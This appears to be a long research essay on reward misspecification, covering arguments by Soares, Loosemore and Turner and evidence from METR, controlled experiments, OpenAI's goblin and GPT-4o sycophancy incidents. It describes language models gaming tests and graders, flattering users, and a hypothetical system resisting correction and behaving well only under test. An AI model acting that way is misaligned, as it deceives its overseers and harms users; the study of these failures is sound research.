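If a system will not correct its own objective, its designers might still do so. Soares describes how this could fail, using the example of a system that currently gives high ratings to outcomes with many smiling dolls and learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value. Its world model predicts that further examples would lower the rating of dolls, and that it would then make fewer of them. It also predicts that it could delete the part of itself that learns from examples. If it expects a million dolls under its present rating and a thousand if it accepts the correction, it will judge the correction an enormous loss, because its present rating is the only standard it has for comparing the two futures.

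Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the argument for agents in general. An agent that loves books has reason to avoid acquiring the goal of burning them, because it would then work against what it now cares about. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and notes that it covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will drop a subgoal when it learns of a better way to reach the same end.

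Both Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust its promises, or delete a part of its goal that takes up too much storage and will probably never matter. It might also have a final goal about its own goals. Designers could aim for this last exception, because a system that wanted to have the goals they intended would welcome correction. Soares wrote in 2015 that nobody had a complete proposal for a system that gives a low rating to removing its own learning mechanism.

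On this argument, a better understanding of people could make the error harder to find. A system that knows its operators would disapprove of its objective can predict that they will change it if they notice the error. Soares points out that such a system may pass every test, because passing is its only way out of the test environment.

The goal-preservation argument applies only to a system that has a goal about the future, can represent the possibility that someone will change that goal, and has some means of preventing the change. The boat-racing agent showed no sign of any of these, and OpenAI could have retrained it on a better reward without resistance. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect every system with a misspecified reward to resist correction.

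### Loosemore's objection

In one popular scenario, an AI told to maximise human happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore objects to calling such a machine superintelligent, because most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed the same thing.

Loosemore argues that the scenario assumes a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. The system stores its goals as explicit statements, reasons from them step by step and maximises a calculated utility. It must also treat its conclusions as final, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a superintelligent system would know that a concept like happiness has vague boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers could tell it that the drip plan conflicts with their intentions and is evidence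 of a design error. The scenario works only if the system answers that it does not care. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could know it is fallible and still behave as if it were infallible.

Loosemore proposes an alternative called "swarm relaxation", in which a large number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single goal statement controls such a system, so it would reject a plan that violated thousands of ordinary assumptions about human welfare. He counts about seven billion people as working examples of this design, and no working example of a logical AI with general intelligence. He predicts that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself along these lines.

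Part of this argument misses Soares's point. Knowing that your reasoning is fallible gives you grounds to doubt your conclusions, but the boat-racing system is right that the lagoon yields more points, so rechecking that conclusion would never reveal a mistake. The objective is mistaken only by the standard of what the designers wanted, and the system applies that standard only if its design or training leads it to. The prediction about self-repair has the same weakness, since the system would have to use its old goal to choose its new design.

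Loosemore's argument is stronger when an objective contains a concept that the system has to interpret. Unlike a game score, "make people happy" needs interpretation, and a system that understands people can use that understanding to decide what the words mean. Language models receive many of their tasks in this form. A user writes an instruction in ordinary words, and the model generally responds to its ordinary meaning.

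*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) builds on this fact. In a 2017 talk, Soares showed the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, usually did what its users intended and could sort good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. The essay concludes that specifying human values is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Soares and Yudkowsky, had made it sound. It does not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values. The essay quotes Soares's reply that people had always expected an AI to work out what humans value, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

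Both sides of that exchange accept that capable systems will understand human intentions, and the essay shows that they can also state them usefully. But training also shapes how a model interprets instructions. If a numerical reward favoured a slightly wrong interpretation, the model may have learned that one, even if it can explain the right one well.

### Reward need not become the goal

Soares and Loosemore argue about a system that already has the specified objective as its goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doubts that training usually produces such a system. *When is reward ever the optimization target* summarises his view that an agent comes to pursue reward only under conditions too narrow to apply to future systems trained by reinforcement learning.

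During training, reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen the robot's ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so nothing has strengthened button-pressing. Even if it later learns what the button does, it may go on tidying rather than press it.

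An error in the reward does not always become an error in the learned objective. Rewarding the robot as much for pressing the button as for tidying is a serious fault in the specification, but it has no effect if the robot never presses the button during training. Likewise, in the three-behaviour example in the previous section, training cannot reinforce C if the system never tries it, although the system will probably try C in a long run.

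Turner's argument is no reason to worry less about behaviour that training did reward. The boat hit the targets in the lagoon, and every lap made further laps more likely. It keeps circling even if its policy contains nothing that amounts to wanting points. The argument also applies when the reward is correct, as it was for the CoinRun agent, which still learned the wrong goal.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithm clearly matters, because some programs predict how much reward each action would bring and choose the one with the most, so they are built to pursue reward. Language models raise another difficulty for the robot example, because they are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model gains reward by reasoning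 about what its grader will accept, it will probably reason that way more often.

### What the claims predict

Consider a language model that has to write a program and discovers that it can pass the automated tests without solving the problem. The four claims lead to different expectations:

| Claim | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Understanding is not adoption (Soares, Bostrom) | It may exploit the tests even when it can explain that nobody wants this |
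| A good reasoner rejects absurd readings (Loosemore) | It should exploit less as its understanding improves, and stop when someone points out the intention |
| Reward shapes a policy (Turner) | It should repeat the kinds of exploit that training rewarded, without necessarily seeking reward elsewhere |
| Agents preserve their goals (Omohundro, Bostrom) | It should act to prevent its developers from training the behaviour away |

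In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a direct test of what happens when someone points out the intention. It measured how often reward hacking occurred under five versions of a prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with nothing added | 80% |
| Adds a request to keep to methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
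| Adds a request not to cheat | 80% |
| Adds a request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Adds that the work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, and asks for no shortcuts | 70% |

Loosemore's view implies that the second prompt should have helped a great deal, but it did not help at all. It is less certain whether it made matters worse. All five figures are multiples of five, as they would be if METR had made 20 attempts with each prompt. The rise from 80 to 95 percent would then come from three attempts, and the drop to 70 percent from two. The safer reading is that exploitation remained common under every wording.

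These rates alone do not prove that the model understood what it was doing wrong. It might have thought the designer would accept its method. The reasoning that models write before answering is better evidence. Rogero quotes such reasoning from OpenAI models during training. In one passage, the model proposes to "fudge" a task by making a verification step always return true, and in another, the model calls its plan the "simplest hack". Rogero also reports that models sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while referring to that instruction in their reasoning. This is hard to explain as a failure to notice what people wanted.

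Other cases are more ambiguous. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale, which Thaman takes to suggest that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Some of those models may have misjudged what their users would accept, and a better grasp of human intentions might help them. Others may have produced a justification for something they would have done anyway, and the two cases cannot be told apart from the written rationale.

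*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* supports METR's result. It describes tests in four scenarios, adapted from earlier work on chess, programming and shutdown, with another language model as the judge. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scenarios far more than the other models did, often after being told not to. Models also act against their own statements outside programming. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT would say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them.

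Evidence from later models is mixed on Loosemore's view. In the four-scenario tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exploited less than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as his view would predict. But Rogero, who writes for MIRI, finds that exploits grew more sophisticated through 2026, while studies disagree on whether more capable models exploit more often. Models that behave well on standard tasks may also start exploiting when the tasks get harder. Models' understanding has improved throughout this period without a steady decline in exploitation.

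So models can represent an intention, even cite it, and still act against it, as Soares said a system could. This does not show that they have a fixed goal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Training that rewarded passing tests by any means would produce a habit of exploiting tests, which could coexist with good behaviour in conversations without tests. A model that pursued high scores as a final goal might behave in the same way, since it would have no reason to cheat when honest work scored just as well. Some evidence does point to a more general aim. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, found that o3 increasingly favoured its grader over people as training went on. But exploiting a test is different from resisting correction, which METR's five prompts did not test for.

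Counting exploits cannot distinguish a habit from a goal that the model acts to protect, but the difference affects how to repair the model. Training on a corrected reward should weaken a habit, much as a few randomly placed coins improved the CoinRun agent. If the model has a goal it acts to protect, the same training may instead teach it to behave well only when it expects a test.

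## Controlled experiments in which the intended objective is known

METR tested finished models, whose training rewards outsiders cannot inspect, so it could not trace an exploit back to an error in the reward. In controlled experiments, researchers choose a task simple enough that they can write down its true reward, then write a proxy reward that differs from it in a known way. They train a system on the proxy alone but calculate both rewards, so they can see what a designer with only the proxy would miss.

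In *SimHack* (2026), a language model writes programs for problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. It receives 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if the code passes either a full set of tests or a weaker check. In one version, the weaker check runs only the examples printed in the problem, so a program that hard-codes those answers scores as high as one that solves the problem. The researchers run the full tests on every program so they can tell the two apart.

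### Larger networks, lower true reward

In 2022, Pan and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind, using four simulators. In the traffic simulator, a trained policy drives some of the cars on a highway with a merge or a bottleneck. In the COVID-19 simulator, the policy tightens or loosens social distancing rules each day for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the insulin simulator, the policy chooses a dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, the policy flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

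The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies, covering the errors of weighting, concept and scope described earlier. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks usually received more proxy reward. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the networks got larger, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

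| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
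| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |

The clearest case is a traffic simulation in which a trained policy controls a car merging from a ramp onto a highway, where the other cars drive as people would. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded the policy for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

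Stopping the car on the ramp can earn a higher reward because it can raise the average speed. In a hypothetical case, 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone drives at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stops and the other 19 drive at 22, the average is 20.9, but the person in the stopped car does not reach their destination. The smaller networks showed no sign of this behaviour, so a designer who extrapolated from their results would have expected a larger network to merge more smoothly.

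The failures in the COVID-19 and insulin simulators are more debatable. The larger COVID-19 networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward includes political cost, and people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the treatment cost more overall, which counted as a failure because the true reward was cost. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment. In their diabetes experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues made the opposite choice, using the patient's health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Both experiments show what happens when two rewards differ, but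 the researchers chose which reward to call "true".

Besides network size, Pan and colleagues tested three other sources of optimisation pressure, each in a single simulator. In Riverraid, under the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it. They class that proxy as harmless, so their count of five harmful proxies may be too low. In the traffic simulator, letting the policy choose accelerations on a finer scale reduced true reward and left proxy reward about the same. In the COVID-19 simulator, testing more of the population gave the policy better information, and true reward fell only slightly.

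### Harmless proxies and the search for warning signs

A faulty proxy can also lead to good behaviour. One Riverraid proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less, as the proxy encouraged, but they also flew better, which let them survive longer and score points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a simulator bug that could hold the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without having to shoot.

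A proxy can be strongly correlated with the true reward and still lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 attempts by each policy, once very early in training and once when proxy reward was at its highest. The correlation was lower after training but usually still strongly positive, even though true reward had fallen. Pairs with a very high correlation showed no reward hacking. The only negative correlation came from using average speed as the proxy at the merge, which is the study's best-known example but its least typical. A designer who checked correlations beforehand and rejected only proxies with a weak or negative one would have accepted most of the harmful proxies.

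They also looked for a way to recognise a bad policy without knowing the true reward. Their method requires one policy that people have already checked and found acceptable. A detector runs the new policy in the simulator and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action. A large difference counts as a warning. The researchers tested several detectors on 74 policies. One researcher had labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward and left out unclear cases.

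A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random problematic policy more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50 percent. A detector that averaged the differences scored 89 percent on the traffic bottleneck but 45 percent on the COVID-19 task. Another, which used the gap between the largest and smallest differences, scored 88 percent on the COVID-19 task but 57 percent when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and a designer would need the true reward to know which one to trust on a new task.

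These detectors measure how unusual a policy is, and a policy can be unusual because it is better. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors during training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that this would also optimise the policy against the detector. The detector would then be part of the specified objective, and the policy could learn to exploit its errors.

### Experts who write faulty rewards by accident

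Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards on purpose, whereas *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied whether experts write them by accident. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trying one, training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight self-driving papers whose authors described their design process.

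Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All had taken a thorough course in reinforcement learning or used it in research, and 17 were doctoral students.

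Participants could have given the agent a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. This reward matches the goal exactly, and each of the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 percent) had written rewards that would lead even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in at least some layouts.

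One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for the reverse, and −0.05 for being both. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and remain hungry. In the smaller of the two grids used, the longest walk from water to food takes nine steps, and the agent has only about a 39 percent chance of finishing it without becoming thirsty. If it stays at the water and drinks, it earns 0.5 on most steps. The same participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

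Booth and colleagues attribute most such errors to participants rating how good each situation was and using the ratings as rewards, which 83 percent of them did. A learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good situation that an agent can hold for 200 steps may yield more total reward than a very good one that is hard to reach. The CoastRunners boat stayed in its lagoon for the same reason. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

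Many participants also fitted their reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did far better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient, because a large advantage under any one of the three algorithms counts. One person abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm for one that scored about 1,000. A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and then changed only how much later rewards count. The rankings of the rewards before and after the change were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

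Participants watched their agents train but did not notice the flaws in their rewards. Booth and colleagues did not test why, but their set-up suggests two reasons. First, each run placed the food and water at random and kept them there. A third of the 12 possible placements use opposite corners, so if all are equally likely, someone who trains three agents has about a 30 percent chance of never seeing one. Second, a poor result was ambiguous, since the reward might be wrong or the algorithm might need more time or other settings. Trial and error showed participants which reward suited their algorithm in the layouts they happened to see, which is weak evidence that the reward correctly described the task.

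A follow-up, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), proposes checking a reward directly by measuring how closely its ranking of different behaviours matches a person's. This check can mislead if people's rankings do not reflect what they want.

### Language models trained on faulty rewards

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, extended this design to language models by converting the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Each environment has an observed reward, the proxy, and a hidden reward, the true one. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but the observed reward comes from entering arrow tiles in the right direction.

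Researchers trained four versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. After training on Boat Race, the two largest models stepped on and off a single arrow tile, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between the two rewards.

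The behavior resembles that in CoastRunners, except that here completing laps earned slightly more than the back-and-forth trick, even under the faulty observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the task and scored 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden one. The trained models found the back-and-forth trick first, and the observed reward gave them almost no incentive to explore further. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure of exploration.

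In the Absent Supervisor task, the agent can take a short route across a penalty square. The observed reward subtracts the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always subtracts it. The two smallest models ended with hidden rewards near zero. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached a hidden reward of about 10 and an observed reward of about 25. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25 and 40, though its runs stopped before training had settled. The larger models earned higher hidden rewards, unlike Pan and colleagues' larger networks on the merge task, but the gap of about 15 points between observed and hidden reward remained.

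Çağatan and Zhao tried to break these habits on Absent Supervisor by scoring individual steps as well as whole attempts, by prompting the model to explore, and by letting it see ten past steps instead of two. The exploration prompt only delayed the outcome, and the other two made no difference. A bonus for more varied output had no effect when small and produced incoherent text when large.

The same study also trained models on two tasks whose observed reward was correct. In one, the layout changes between training and testing, and models of all sizes improved. In the other, the agent must cross an island safely. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning quickly lost less reward than wandering, while a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in one run. A low hidden score therefore does not by itself prove that the reward was misspecified.

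The same paper reports reward hacking in models with no training on these tasks, but that evidence is weaker because the prompts did not state the goal. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward on Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. That is still well below 48, but much of the original shortfall must have come from not knowing the task.

### A score of 0.50 and falling accuracy

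*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a practical project. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One measured correctness by the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text, and the other three penalised too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

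At step 500 of training, the model gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and about 88 percent of answers drew on the retrieved text, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. Training broke down around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short and doubled the limit, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

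The reward included the intended goal, correctness, but its other terms were easier to score on and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Verma argues that no choice of weights would have fixed this. Giving correctness more weight brings the reward closer to correctness alone. A model trained on correctness alone also broke down, at about step 600, after making excessive numbers of searches, so the extra terms were of some benefit.

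Verma's repair made the four other terms depend on correctness. If *F* is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, the new reward is

*F* + *F* × *σ*(*F*) × (the other terms),

where *σ* is a smooth function that rises from 0.5 to 0.73 over this range. The multiplier *F* × *σ*(*F*) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one, so good search habits earn nothing unless the answer is at least partly right. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in a later comparison a model trained without this multiplier did worse but did not break down. The repair also requires reference answers, and a model that is right often enough to earn the extra terms.

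Verma noticed the decline by checking accuracy on separate questions, but ordinary performance measures do not always reveal an exploit. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), researchers trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes, such as a score field that the model could edit. The models often learned to use the loopholes while their standard task scores held steady or improved.

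### Flawed tests that did little harm

Programming models often train on automated tests, which can accept wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the harm this does, using flaws that nobody had planted. MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 more to each. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with the same 250 problems, random seeds and amount of training. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, including the analysis and the threshold for a harmful result.

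The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained using GRPO for 400 steps with five seeds. Models that trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On 292 new problems, graded with extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower. The data were compatible with anything from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher, which excludes the 1.5-point drop that Zhang had set as the threshold for harm. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. Nor did it grow in two other small models, even over 800 steps, though for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points.

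So the proxy reward was inflated and the true reward barely changed. Zhang's explanation is that a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so GRPO favours neither when both appear in the same group of attempts. In the worked example with three behaviours, by contrast, C took over because it earned more than B. Training did favour wrong programs when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in 12 to 14 percent of groups with at least one pass. But the untrained models already produced the same wrong answers, and training did not make them more common among the programs that passed.

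Other researchers have found that training amplifies such errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose that the difference depends on how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. They trained a very small language model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some versions every problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one. The grader's overall error rate was the same in every version.

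Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5 percent when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16 percent when all 64 shared one. The shared-answer figure ranged from 2 to 56 percent over ten runs, so the increase was not clear. With GRPO, it was unmistakable. The increase happens because training on any problem adjusts the same parameters. Training on a problem where a given wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on every problem, while training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

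They then compared two repairs to a grader that had both kinds of flaw. One removed the shared wrong answer and the other removed all the separate ones, and each corrected exactly 64 errors. Accuracy was 99 percent after removing the shared answer and 91 percent after the other repair. With a higher learning rate, meaning larger updates at each step, the gap grew to 38 points. The grader's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a designer who watched only the reward would have seen almost no difference.

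This may explain Zhang's result, since a flaw in one problem's tests seldom helps with another. It may also explain why exploits spread in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where the models could cheat on any problem by editing the test file. After training, they still cheated in 10 to 14 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests on unfamiliar LeetCode problems. Li and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely real models and graders share errors. It also fits Zhang's data imperfectly. Li and colleagues' small model became less likely to give wrong answers that only one problem accepted, while the share of such answers from Zhang's models stayed level.

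### Limits of the experimental designs

Most of these researchers chose the flaw themselves. Pan and colleagues wrote their nine proxies, and Li and colleagues taught their model the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. Such experiments can measure the effects of an error, but Pan and colleagues' finding that five of the nine proxies were harmful does not estimate how often real rewards do harm. Booth and colleagues measured how often people made mistakes unprompted, but only on one grid task, in a one-hour session, with participants who were nearly all students. The language models trained in these studies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

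The true rewards are also simple, but they can still be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that had earned reward but failed the extra tests. Only about 48 percent contained real errors. Many of the rest failed because the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. Zhang had first estimated 69 percent, but closer checking showed that more of the programs had no real errors. The measure of true quality was still a proxy, even with about a hundred tests for each short Python problem.

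Above all, these researchers can calculate the true reward. Verma could see accuracy fall because every question had a reference answer, and used the same answers to repair the reward. Someone who trains a model to give good advice, or to write software that will still be easy to maintain in five years, has no such answers. Without them, Verma would have seen a rising score and well-sourced answers at step 1,000, and could not have measured the fall in accuracy.

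## Observations of trained and deployed systems

Unlike Verma, developers of commercial AI systems usually have no reference answers, so they have to decide what else to measure besides the specified objective. Three well-documented errors in deployed systems and one review of published research show what their measurements missed and how people eventually discovered it.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that let users choose a personality for the model. One option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about knowledge. OpenAI used a separate reward signal to encourage this style during reinforcement learning. The signal was intended to make the model a playful mentor, but it also gave especially high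 scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's increasing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, and the habit continued.

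A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same task during training. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher. Comparing answers to the same task controls for the possibility that tasks that elicit creature words are also easier to score well on.

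OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the model's mentions of goblins appeared in other conversations. As training went on, mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. Shared parameters probably explain this, as in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

Later models could also pick up the habit through supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains models to imitate example answers. Earlier models wrote some of those examples, so once rewarded answers mentioned goblins, the examples did too. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

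OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit of mentioning creatures. It also stopped rewarding mentions of creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with a Nerdy option. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the mentions. The instruction changes what the model writes but not its parameters, and by then the error no longer depended on the reward that had caused it.

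According to OpenAI, a typical bug shows up as a collapsing test score or a spike in a training metric, which can be traced to a specific change. The repeated mentions of goblins in the model's answers produced neither. One likely reason is that the reward scored answers one at a time. A careful grader might well approve of a single answer with a charming goblin in it. The problem was the repetition across thousands of answers, which a score for a single answer cannot measure.

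OpenAI's explanation fits the evidence well, but the company did not report the most direct test, which would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and count uses of "goblin" again. The Nerdy instructions themselves invite whimsical language, so they probably account for some of the concentration. The harm was trivial, and the investigation was possible because "goblin" was rare and easy to count. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident wording instead, developers would find the change much harder to notice or search for.

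### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's tests did not prevent it.

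OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the intended objective was clear. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

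Pan and colleagues would call this misweighting. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes an error of scope. The company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may press thumbs-up when the model agrees and regret the decision a month later, but the button records only the first reaction.

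OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour before release:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model informally, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

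No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because its quantitative results were good, despite a few people's unfavorable impressions.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared to be. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the update had just begun rewarding the model for the same feedback. A model trained this way will tend to do well on the test, so the test lacked the independence that Everitt and colleagues' result requires. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but it was not quantified.

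The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

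OpenAI could restore an old model without knowing which part of the new reward was at fault. Its lasting changes were mostly to its checks. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction in training. Long-term satisfaction would reflect more of what the company wants than a feedback button does, but it is still a proxy, since people can remain satisfied with bad advice for years.

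OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not quantify how much each change contributed. There is therefore good evidence that a model passed its tests and then behaved badly, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause. Controlled studies of how training can mislead the people who rate a model's answers bear more directly on the signal's role.

### Cost as a measure of health

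A more harmful error went undetected for years in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Many health systems run programmes that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

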